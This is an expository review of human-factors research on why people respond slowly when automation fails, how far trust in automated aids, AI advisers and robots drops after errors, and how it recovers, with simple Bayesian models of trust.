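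Drivers need to diagnose less than pilots because they can often respond the same way whatever has failed, by taking the wheel and slowing down. But they don't always know what they have done. *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (Mineta Transportation Institute, 2019) describes a simulator experiment in which more than three-quarters of the 40 drivers accelerated and steered after the automation disengaged. A third of these drivers later said they had braked. Half of all the drivers said they never saw the visual warning, although every driver also received a sound. These answers depend on memory, so the drivers may have known what they were doing at the time and misremembered it.

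### Expecting the car to act

People also respond late when they see a hazard but expect the system to deal with it. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson, 2018) explains driving as a continuous attempt to predict what will happen next and to reduce the difference between prediction and reality. On this account, a driver who expects the car to brake has no reason to act when an obstacle appears. The driver is surprised only when the car fails to brake, and by then may have little time left to respond.

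In three experiments by Victor and colleagues, an automated car followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour without a collision, the car in front swerved to reveal a full garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane. In the second and third experiments, which had 76 drivers in total, the automated car did not brake, and 21 drivers (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it.

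Requiring drivers to hold the steering wheel did not help. In the third experiment, the car reminded 30 drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and nine of them crashed. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel before the collision. Of the 30 drivers reminded only to watch the road, seven crashed. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) analysed the 76 drives in more detail and found that requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

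Even a short hesitation could lead to a crash because drivers had so little time. The object came into full view about 3 s before the car would reach it. At 70 km/h, the car covers 58 m in 3 s and needs about 24 m to stop if the driver brakes hard, at 8 m/s². A driver therefore had to start braking within 1.8 s, or steer slightly later, so waiting a second or two to see what the car would do took too long. Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and the most common explanation was that they trusted the car to cope.

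It is unclear how much of this was due to expectation. Nobody drove manually towards the same object, so the experiments can't show how many people would have hit it without automation. Attention also played some part. In the third experiment, about 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away from the road at least once in the last 5 s, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. Drivers on a test track, with two experimenters in the car, also may not have feared a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Two of the drivers who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene.

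If wrong expectations cause the delay, correcting them should shorten it. Before the third experiment, drivers attended half an hour of training that covered the car's limitations, including its inability to detect objects on the road. They also watched a video of a driver dealing with such an obstacle. Sixteen of these 60 drivers (27%) crashed, compared with 5 of 16 (31%) in the second experiment, who had only read a two-page manual. The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the training did not solve the problem. Some drivers may have given more weight to half an hour of faultless driving than to a lesson they had attended up to two weeks earlier.

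Experiencing a failure may correct people's expectations better than being warned about one. People in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues responded faster to a second take-over than to a first, although they had also practised the movements by then. But in Victor's second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane fifteen minutes before the garbage bag appeared, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Despite this warning that the car could fail, five drivers hit the bag. They may have learned that the car could drift but not that it could overlook an obstacle.

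Unmet expectations can slow people even without automation. *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025) found that people driving a virtual car braked more slowly when an expected distraction did not occur, though they kept to their lane more precisely. Surprise may therefore add to the time people spend waiting for the car to act.

### Faded skill

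Loss of manual skill should affect the last part of the response, when the person corrects the problem. It is the hardest cause to study in a laboratory, because volunteers who have just learned a task have no long-held skill to lose. The delays in most of the experiments above therefore cannot come from lost skill. A pilot or plant operator who has not worked by hand for years could do worse than any of the volunteers.

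Bainbridge's remedy was to have operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. Kessel and Wickens (1982) found that people who had first controlled their tracking task by hand were later better at detecting failures as monitors than people who had only monitored. Manual experience therefore seems to help people notice failures as well as correct them, but the experiment did not test how often they would need to refresh that experience.

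Kerstholt and Passenier found something similar for diagnosis. When they took the aids away, students who had entered the readings themselves approached problems in a more structured way than those who had used the fully automatic aid. The automatic-aid group had little time to forget the skill, so they had probably never learned it. Bainbridge feared the same for the next generation of operators.

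### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

If passive watching causes much of the delay, people should cope worse with a failure when the system had been doing more of the work. Wickens compares automation to a tree felled by a lumberjack, which falls harder the taller it is. More automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails.

The height of the tree represents the degree of automation, which depends on what kind of work the system does and how much of it. Wickens gives the example of a system that helps pilots avoid collisions. A simple version shows all nearby aircraft, while a more selective one shows only the greatest threat. Both help the pilot assess the situation. A more automated version suggests several ways to escape, such as climbing or turning left. The most automated version decides that the aircraft should climb and may carry out the manoeuvre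 itself.

Wickens and colleagues tested the analogy with a simulated robotic arm based on one that astronauts use. People steered the arm past obstacles unaided, steered it along an orange line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line. The orange line improved speed and accuracy, and the autopilot improved them further. On the seventh trial, the system used wrong coordinates that would have sent the arm into a table, and the collision warning failed too. People using the autopilot did worst, while those steering along the line did only slightly worse than those working without automation, even though the line was now wrong.

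Wickens was also one of the researchers who, with Linda Onnasch and others, combined 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis (2014). Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few had reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues put the conditions in order, from least to most automated and from worst to best performance, and treated conditions that did not differ significantly as tied. They then calculated how well the two orders matched using Kendall's tau. Apart from an adjustment for ties:

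tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of +1 means every increase in automation improved performance, and −1 means every increase made it worse. The researchers averaged the tau values across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
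| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, automation helped while it worked, but situation awareness and performance after returning to manual control both fell as automation increased, which is consistent with the analogy. Tau measures how consistently performance falls as automation increases, not how far it falls, so a tau of −0.34 can't be converted into seconds of delay.

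There is also much less evidence on failures than on normal operation. Five of the nine experiments found worse return-to-manual performance with more automation, three found almost no relationship and one found the reverse. The average was significant in a one-sided test for harm (p = 0.03), but a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

Onnasch and colleagues found a far stronger effect, an average tau of −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, when they looked at six experiments that compared systems that inform people with systems that also choose or carry out an action. They concluded that the greatest danger comes when people stop choosing what to do. This is plausible and fits the robotic arm findings and the generation effect. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured return-to-manual performance, with values of −0.82 and −1. Two of the meta-analysts had worked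 on both.

Jamieson and Skraaning object to using such results to predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that designers cannot deduce the behaviour of complex systems from laboratory data because it is too unpredictable. The objection has some force, because students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, often on simplified tasks. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that experiments with experts had different results, but there were only three, which is too few to settle the question. David Kaber made a separate criticism, doubting that the model was useful for design. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others would meet some of these concerns.

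### Less automation, or a clearer view of it

Endsley and Kiris's results suggest using an intermediate degree of automation that helps while keeping the person involved. Endsley and Kaber tested this with 30 people and a more demanding control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). When the computer carried out the actions, people performed best under normal conditions but recovered worse from failures than when they had been acting themselves. Automating the choice between options was associated with higher situation awareness, which does not fit well with the idea that people fall out of the loop because choices are taken away from them.

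Partial automation can also help people notice problems. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when automation did part of their work than when it did all of it. But Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks. A designer who chooses an intermediate degree therefore accepts worse performance when the automation works in return for a better response when it fails. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare and how serious the failures are.

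Wickens hoped to avoid this trade-off by giving people a clearer view of what the automation is doing. He and colleagues, including Fitri Trapsilawati, tested this with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. An automated aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, and after several blocks of good advice it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. The standard radar display showed the aircraft from above, which made conflicts in height hard to see. Half the participants also had a display showing the aircraft from the side.

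Without the side view, controllers resolved far fewer conflicts on this first failure than when the aid was correct. The side view removed much of this loss and slightly improved performance when the aid was working. It also improved situation awareness, which supports the view that awareness affects how people respond to failures. But the controllers had to accept or reject each recommendation, which gave them a reason to look at the display before anything went wrong. A driver whose car acts without needing approval has no such prompt, and the drivers in Victor's study hit the obstacle despite having a clear view of it.

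## Why does trust fall so far after one failure?

A driver who hits a garbage bag while waiting for the car to brake will probably trust the car less on the next drive. People who call this fall in trust disproportionate may mean that one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it, that trust falls further than the evidence warrants, or that a machine loses more trust than a person who makes the same error. None of these claims follows from the others, and the evidence for the first is much better than for the other two.

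### Small gains and large losses

Much of this research goes back to an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray (1992), in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control, and they rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply both times a pump failed to respond accurately, on trials 26 and 40 of 60. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that the faults varied in length, with a pump failing for one trial on one day and for every trial on another.

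Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a report for the US Air Force, reproduce it. With the constants multiplied out, it reads:

trust now = 0.570 × trust before − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before

"Before" means one trial earlier. Performance is a percentage of the best the plant could do. The fault term is a code from 1 to 4, corresponding to average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% in what the pump delivered.

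A fault of the largest size immediately lowers trust by 4 × 0.740 = 2.96 points, a third of the distance from 1 to 10. Performance would have to fall by 48 percentage points to lower trust as much. In this equation, equal rises and falls in performance change trust by the same amount, so the asymmetry comes from the fault term. People apparently reacted to the pump's misbehaviour as well as to the loss of output. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes similar results from process-control experiments, where temporary errors reduced trust although they had no lasting effect on the plant.

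Other experiments found the same asymmetry. In Manzey and colleagues (2012), an automated aid succeeded about 20 times and failed once or twice, and people's trust fell sharply after the failures. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a process with an aid that identified faults. The aid's failures changed people's trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. But failures were rare in all these experiments, which may be why they affected people so strongly.

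Yang and colleagues therefore made failures common. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, people saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, people gave a final answer, and the computer told them whether that answer was right. They then marked their trust in the aid on a line, and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. People knew that it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

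| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Mean change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Two other combinations were too rare to analyse. When the person's own answers were the same and only the aid's advice differed, a failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. For example, when people were right both times, bad advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and good advice raised it by 1.2. The drops also varied widely, with standard deviations of 4.2 to 4.6 points, about as large as the drops themselves, so some people must have hardly changed their ratings.

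A bad outcome made the drop in trust larger. People who started with the right answer lost 5.0 points of trust if they switched to the aid's wrong answer, and 3.7 points if they kept their own. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid's advice was equally wrong in both cases. But the comparison may be skewed because people chose whether to follow the aid. They may have followed it when they trusted it most, and so had more trust to lose.

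The change in trust also depended on whether the person's own first answer was right. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when that answer was wrong and by 1.2 points when it was right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the first answer was right and by 4.2 points when it was wrong, although this second difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

These drops are much smaller than those in the pasteurisation plant. Even the worst combination lowered trust by 5% of the scale, while Lee and Moray's largest fault lowered it by about 33%. The tasks differ in too many ways to isolate one reason, but two seem likely. Yang's participants had learned beforehand that the aid made mistakes, and they saw one every few trials, whereas Lee and Moray's participants had watched the pumps work for 25 trials before the first fault.

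### How an unbiased learner would react

People can react more to a failure than to a success without the "negativity bias" that Yang and colleagues list among the general properties of trust. If a system has mostly worked, someone who correctly updates their estimate of its reliability will react more to a failure, because they already expected another success and would learn little from it.

A simple model makes this easier to see. Guo and Yang (2020) proposed that a person's trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its average is:

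trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds to *a* and each failure adds to *b*. If both add 1, the model describes an unbiased learner who counts successes and failures. Starting *a* and *b* at 1 gives an initial trust of 0.5, which suits a person with no idea whether the system will work.

After 20 successes, *a* is 21 and *b* is still 1:

- Trust is 21/22 = 0.955.
- If the next trial is a success, trust rises to 22/23 = 0.957, a gain of 0.002.
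- If the next trial is a failure, trust falls to 21/23 = 0.913, a loss of 0.042.

The failure lowers trust 21 times as much as a success would have raised it, even though this learner is unbiased. In general, the loss from a failure divided by the gain from a success equals *a*/*b*. For an unbiased learner, the asymmetry therefore grows as trust grows and disappears at a trust of 0.5.

The drops in Yang's experiment are close to what this learner would show. If the learner starts with *a* = *b* = 1 and trust stays near 0.7, roughly the average of the three groups' final ratings, then between trials 2 and 40 an average failure would lower trust by 4.5 points out of 100 and an average success would raise it by 1.9. In the table, trust fell by an average of 4.3 points across the three kinds of failure and rose by an average of 1.6 across the three kinds of success. This asymmetry alone doesn't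 show that people gave failures too much weight.

Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on how far trust moved, which fits the counting model less well. Under that model, people with a more reliable aid should have shown a stronger asymmetry, because their trust was higher. With 75 people divided between three groups, the study could have missed an effect.

### Does one failure count for too much?

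Suppose a second person gives each failure five times the weight of a success. After 20 successes, this person's trust is also 0.955. A failure then adds 5 to *b*, and trust falls to 21/27 = 0.778, a drop more than four times as large as the unbiased learner's. To return to 0.955, *a* must again be 21 times *b*. This takes the unbiased learner 21 more successes and the second person 105.

A single steep fall doesn't prove overweighting, however, because the right size of the fall depends on what the person believed beforehand. Suppose someone thinks the system is equally likely to be perfect or to work 80% of the time. After 20 successes, this person is almost certain that it is perfect and expects the next trial to succeed with a probability of 0.998. One failure rules out perfection, so the estimate drops to 0.80. This drop of 0.198 is slightly larger than the drop for the person who counted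 the failure five times, yet it follows exactly from the person's prior beliefs and the evidence.

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), a study of vehicle automation, found that people with good earlier experience of such systems tended to start with higher trust. Participants typically lost trust drastically once they saw that the automation was not perfect.

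A large drop in trust can also be justified when faults persist. The counting model assumes that the system's reliability never changes and that each trial is independent. This is reasonable for an aid that occasionally misjudges a picture, but a broken pump usually stays broken until somebody repairs it. If half of all pump faults last into the next trial, the chance that the pump works on the trial after a fault is about 50%, no matter how good its record was. Some of the faults in Lee and Moray's study persisted, so participants had reason to react strongly.

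Watching the same person through several failures would give better evidence of overweighting. The first failure alone does not show whether someone overweights failures or had believed the system was perfect, but that belief can be lost only once. In the example above, a second failure does not change the trust of the person who had believed in a perfect system, because that person already expects the system to fail one time in five. For the person who counts each failure five times, a second failure in a row lowers trust from 0.778 to 0.656.

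Another approach is to let people use the system for a long time and see where their trust settles. With a system that works 90% of the time, an unbiased learner's trust approaches 0.90 whatever it was at the start. The trust of someone who counts each failure five times approaches 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. The trust of someone who gives extra weight to recent events swings more widely but still averages 0.90.

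Recency needs this separate check because it may well affect trust. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a hidden grid alongside software agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they found. For people who met agents of different capability in quick succession, a model that included carry-over from earlier trials predicted trust better than one based only on the current agent. The researchers suggest that recency may affect how people weigh what they have seen.

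Yang's participants completed only 40 trials, but their final ratings allow a rough version of the long-run test. The middle column below shows the final rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, that an unbiased learner starting at *a* = *b* = 1 would have given.

| Reliability of the aid | Unbiased learner | Participants' mean trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 69 | 56.6 |
| 80% | 79 | 73.8 |
| 90% | 88 | 81.6 |

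All three groups ended with lower ratings than the unbiased learner. To reproduce their ratings, the model must weight a failure 1.3 to 1.8 times as heavily as a success. That would be a modest bias, well below a factor of five.

Even this estimate treats a trust rating as a probability, and people may not use the scale that way. When the same participants filled in a 12-question trust survey at the end, those with the 90% aid averaged 64.9, compared with 81.6 on the trust rating. A researcher who compared only the survey score with the aid's reliability would find a severe bias.

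Averages may also hide different kinds of people. Dekarske and colleagues describe earlier studies that sorted people into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers" by how their trust changed over time.

Suppose four people in five are unbiased learners and the fifth counts each failure ten times. After 20 successes, everyone's trust is 0.955. One failure lowers it to 0.913 for the first four and to 0.656 for the fifth, so the average falls by 0.093, more than twice the unbiased learner's loss. A large average drop in an experiment could therefore come mainly from a minority whose trust falls sharply.

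Researchers could avoid having to interpret trust ratings by asking people to bet. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, analysed the bets of 326 people on whether a robot arm would put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, people bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. Someone who bets on the robot should believe it has at least an even chance of success. The researchers scored confidence from −5 to +5 by making it positive for bets on the robot and negative for bets on the coin.

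A video in which the robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it lowered the score by 3.40 on average, while a video of a success raised it by 1.31. People had never seen the robot work before, so a long record could not explain the difference. The counting model would predict equal changes in both directions for someone who initially gave the robot an even chance of success. Overweighting the failure could explain the larger drop, but people who already expected the robot to succeed also had less room to raise their score. Offering coins with several different odds would show more precisely what people believed before and after each video.

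### Mistakes a person would not make

Madhavan and colleagues (2006) showed that people lose more trust in an automated aid when it makes errors on easy trials than on difficult ones. Their participants looked for targets with the aid's help. In one experiment, the aid missed targets that were either easy or difficult to see. In another, the researchers also varied whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

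Missing an easy target may be stronger evidence that an aid is bad than missing a difficult one. Suppose a good aid misses 1% of easy targets and 30% of difficult ones, while a bad aid misses 20% and 50%. Someone who is 90% sure that the aid is good should be only 31% sure after it misses an easy target, but still 84% sure after it misses a difficult one.

This could also explain why people's own success mattered in Yang's experiment. A person who remembered the right picture unaided had reason to think the trial was easy, so the aid's mistake damaged trust more. Correct advice was more impressive when the person had got the answer wrong. The effect may be a sensible inference about how hard each trial was, although Yang and colleagues treat it as irrational, an example of the contrast effect, in which people judge one thing by comparison with another.

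A machine's failure at a task people find easy suggests that it will fail at harder ones only if people and machines have difficulty with the same things, and often they don't. Software that searches images might miss a target in plain view because of an odd shadow, yet find faint targets that people can't see. Someone who stops trusting it after the obvious miss then loses its help where it is most useful. Similarly, a car that fails to brake for a large, visible object looks hopeless to its driver, although the failure may reveal little about how well the car keeps its lane.

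The kind of error mattered in the betting experiment as well, though the evidence is weaker. The score fell by 2.46 when the robot reached for the bottle and froze, by 1.68 when it put a marker in a mug, and by 0.67 when it threw away a stapler. It rose by 0.19 when the robot threw away a reusable thermos. Violette and colleagues concluded that people forgive a smoothly executed wrong action more readily than a clumsy attempt at the right one. After they corrected for multiple tests, however, the differences between the failures fell just short of their 0.05 threshold for strong evidence (q = 0.068). The thermos result also has a simpler explanation, since 42% of the people who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded.

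### Are people harder on machines?

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) proposed that people hold a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines work almost without error. They expect other people to make mistakes, but a machine's error contradicts what they believed about it. In their experiments, people at first considered an automated decision aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err.

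If this schema is right, trust in a machine should start higher than trust in a person and fall further after the same mistake. The imaginary person in the earlier example, who was almost certain that the system was perfect, behaves this way. We could then explain the fall by people's excessive expectations, without assuming that they judge machine errors differently from human ones.

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose whether a statistical model or a human would make forecasts that determined their pay. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion and explained that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake.

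In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested this comparison with an online experiment that used a simulated medical X-ray task. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI, others that it came from a human expert and the rest that it came from a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then included errors, then was perfect again.

The perfect automation schema predicts that people will trust an AI adviser most at first and lose the most trust in it after errors. In a study that compared an AI, an expert and a novice as advisers, people instead trusted the expert most and the novice least. Trust in all three rose, fell after errors and rose again, and people were no more forgiving of one adviser's errors than another's. The pattern was the same in what people thought of the adviser and in how they used its advice.

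In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues define the alternative as a pattern in which people trust AI less than human advisers throughout, while failure and later successes change trust in both in the same way. This definition is somewhat broader than the X-ray result, in which people trusted the AI less than the expert but more than the novice. Whether people trust a machine less than a person seems to depend on which person they compare it with. An experimenter who measured trust only after a failure could mistake the AI's lower score for a harsher response to machine errors, even though the AI also scored lower than the expert before the failure.

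The X-ray experiment doesn't settle the matter. It found no difference in forgiveness, but it could have missed a small one. Participants also read a label rather than meeting an expert or a novice, and they might have reacted differently to an error by a colleague in the same room. Still, the experiment has a clear advantage over everyday comparisons, in which people and machines differ in reliability, in the errors they make and in whether they can apologise.

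Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between trust and reliance. Dietvorst's participants chose between two forecasters, and a small change in trust can reverse a choice. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise worked by hand. Suppose an operator's trust in a controller is 75 and her confidence in her own control is 72, on the same scale. If a failure lowered her trust by 4 points, or about 5%, she would stop using the controller entirely and switch to manual.

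In one experiment in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people operated a simulated plant with three automatic controllers. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's own leanings accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Someone with no confidence in their own skill may keep using a machine they no longer trust, though Lee also found that operators more often checked automation they distrusted.

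People may also act on lost trust more readily when their partner is a machine. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in two simulated process-control experiments. In the first, people gave less work to partners they trusted less, but the relationship was weaker when the partner was human. After the same fall in trust, people would then take more work away from a machine than from a colleague, perhaps because taking a job back from a colleague is socially awkward. An observer who saw only who did the work could wrongly conclude that the machine had lost more trust.

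## How does trust recover after a failure?

Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurisation plant describes how trust recovers as well as how it is lost. If a pump has the largest fault on one trial and then works again, while the plant's output stays the same, trust falls by 2.96 points on the trial with the fault. On the next trial, 57% of that loss carries over, but the "fault before" term adds 4 × 0.296 = 1.18 points, so trust is only 0.50 points below its starting level. The remaining loss then shrinks by 43% on every trial. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling and settles about 4.1 points below its starting level.

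The equation therefore implies that trust returns almost at once when the machine works again. Drivers' trust did recover about that quickly in one simulator, but the trust of people who used an aid that performed badly at first did not, even after the aid became perfect.

### A single malfunction

In a driving simulator in Ulm, Germany, 31 people rode in a level 3 car that overtook other vehicles by itself while they played Tetris on a tablet. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. Before the fourth rating, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them and went into a safe mode, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road.

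A second experiment with 47 people repeated this and added an explanation. Before the drive, about half of them learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors, and experienced such a malfunction in a practice drive. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

| Group | Before | Just after | One manoeuvre later | Last manoeuvre |
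| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, explanation | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction, no explanation | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction, explanation | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

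In the first experiment, trust fell by 0.63 points after the malfunction and recovered after one more overtaking manoeuvre. An unbiased learner who counts successes and failures would need about as many new successes as it had seen before the failure to regain its earlier trust. People may have regained trust faster because the car dealt with its own fault safely, which could even count in its favour. By the last manoeuvre, trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the experiment had too few participants to rule out a moderate difference.

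Part of the drop in trust probably came from the questionnaire. The rating just after the malfunction used seven questions instead of five, and people also had to judge the car's reliability and competence. Trust fell by 0.11 points even in the group whose car had worked, so the malfunction accounts for about 0.52 points.

A take-over request had a smaller effect. Average trust among all 31 people fell from 5.52 to 5.28, then returned to 5.52. After a second request at the end of the drive, trust continued to fall, from 5.72 to 5.02 in one group and from 5.99 to 5.50 in the other. It is unclear whether repeated requests reduce trust, because people had only one more short stretch of automated driving before the final rating, and that rating used the longer questionnaire again.

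The explanation seems to have prevented most of the loss. Trust fell by 0.08 points in the group that knew about the glare and by 0.47 points in the group that did not. Hearing about the car's limits did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive. But each group had only 11 or 12 people, and the researchers tested each group's ratings separately without testing whether one group's drop was larger. The practice drive alone is unlikely to explain the result, because everyone in the first experiment had also experienced an unexplained malfunction in practice, and their trust still fell when the car malfunctioned again.

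Recovery was less complete in a longer experiment. Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, had 122 students take seven simulated drives in an automated car. In the fourth drive, the car met a hazard and either avoided it, requested a take-over or failed to respond. Trust rose over the first three drives. It fell in the groups whose car had requested a take-over or failed to respond, then rose again, but did not return to its earlier level.

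A car that overlooks a hazard gives its driver more to worry about than a car that signals a fault and pulls over. That could explain why trust recovered fully in the Ulm study but not in Mishler's. However, Mishler reported the recovery for the take-over and failure groups combined, so the lasting loss may not have come only from the drivers whose car overlooked the hazard.

### A bad start

In all these experiments, the car worked well before it failed. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, includes the opposite case, an aid that started badly and improved. People had to identify the dominant colour in a display, and the aid recommended an answer. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another.

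Trust fell both in the group whose aid was getting worse and in the group whose aid was improving. The fall makes sense only for the first group. If the improving aid's reliability rose evenly, 75% of all its advice had been right by the end, so someone who counted successes and failures would have gained trust throughout. In a second experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust increased.

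One explanation, from the researchers' Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, is that people who start with a poor aid soon learn that their own judgement is better and stop considering its advice. They then check the aid less and less. The experiment gave participants no feedback on the aid's performance, so anyone who had stopped checking could not find out that it had improved.

Even people who kept checking would have found the improvement hard to see, because they had only their own answers to compare with the advice. Suppose there are two possible colours, a person is right 70% of the time without help, and the aid's errors are independent of the person's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the aid's reliability is *r*, then:

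agreement = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*)

As the aid improves from 50% to 100%, agreement rises only from 50% to 70%. A perfect aid would still seem wrong on three trials out of ten. For someone who is right 95% of the time, agreement would rise from 50% to 95%, and the improvement would be obvious. If more confident people were also more accurate, this fits another of Rittenberg's findings, that the aid's reliability affected trust more when people were more confident in their own skill.

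But agreement rises in both cases, so poor visibility can explain why trust failed to grow but not why it fell. Explaining the fall requires something like the laboratory's first point, that people had given up on the aid. An experiment could test this by showing half the participants the right answer after each trial. If trust then rose with reliability for them, the early failures would have had a lasting effect mainly because people stopped looking.

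### Early errors and late errors

Rittenberg's results suggest that errors damage trust most at the beginning, but the evidence from other experiments is mixed. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier robot studies in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. In one, people lost more trust in a robot when it failed at the end of a task than when it failed earlier. In the other, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors did more damage at the beginning than at the end.

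Freel's experiment had 364 participants. Each took the role of either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media, and looked at 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI either made no errors or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. After the last image, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

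Trust ratings were lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. Averaged over severe and mild errors, the effect of timing was small, with ratings of 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last.

These ratings can't show whether an early or a late error lowers trust more when it happens, because each person gave only one rating, after the final image. Someone who saw the error first had since seen 13 correct classifications, while someone who saw it last had seen none, so only the first person's rating could include any recovery. The drivers in Ulm would have shown the same pattern if the researchers had taken only a final rating, since a malfunction before the last manoeuvre would have left no time for trust to return. A fair comparison needs ratings just before and just after each error, and again after an equal number of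 successes.

People's comments suggest that some regained trust. In the social media setting, those who saw a severe error first often said their impression improved as the AI got later images right, while people in the military setting tended to stay wary. Freel and colleagues conclude that high stakes make late, severe errors more damaging to trust. Compared with no error, such an error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and by 0.55 points in the social media setting, though the smaller drop was not significant. With about 23 people in each condition, the difference between the settings could easily be due to chance, and the main analysis found no significant effect of setting.

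Findings on trust recovery may also depend on what researchers measure. In a student experiment that the Berlin University Alliance presented in 2025, people rated an AI as more trustworthy when its error came early rather than late, but followed its advice equally in both cases. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) also examined how the timing of errors affects willingness to follow AI advice. This willingness is closer to reliance than to trust, so the paper's results may differ from those of studies that collect trust ratings.

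The results conflict less if we separate a single early error from a long run of errors. After one error, people usually keep watching and can see the successes that follow. They have reason to stop watching an aid that is wrong half the time at first, and then its later successes have no effect on their trust. This would not explain Rossi's result, which may have more to do with how severe the errors were.

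### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Designers can also try to restore trust through what the system tells people. Researchers have mostly tested four strategies, often with robots: apologising, explaining the failure, promising to do better and denying responsibility.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested an apology on 30 students who worked with a four-legged robot. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. After each failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100.

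| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | After a short pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

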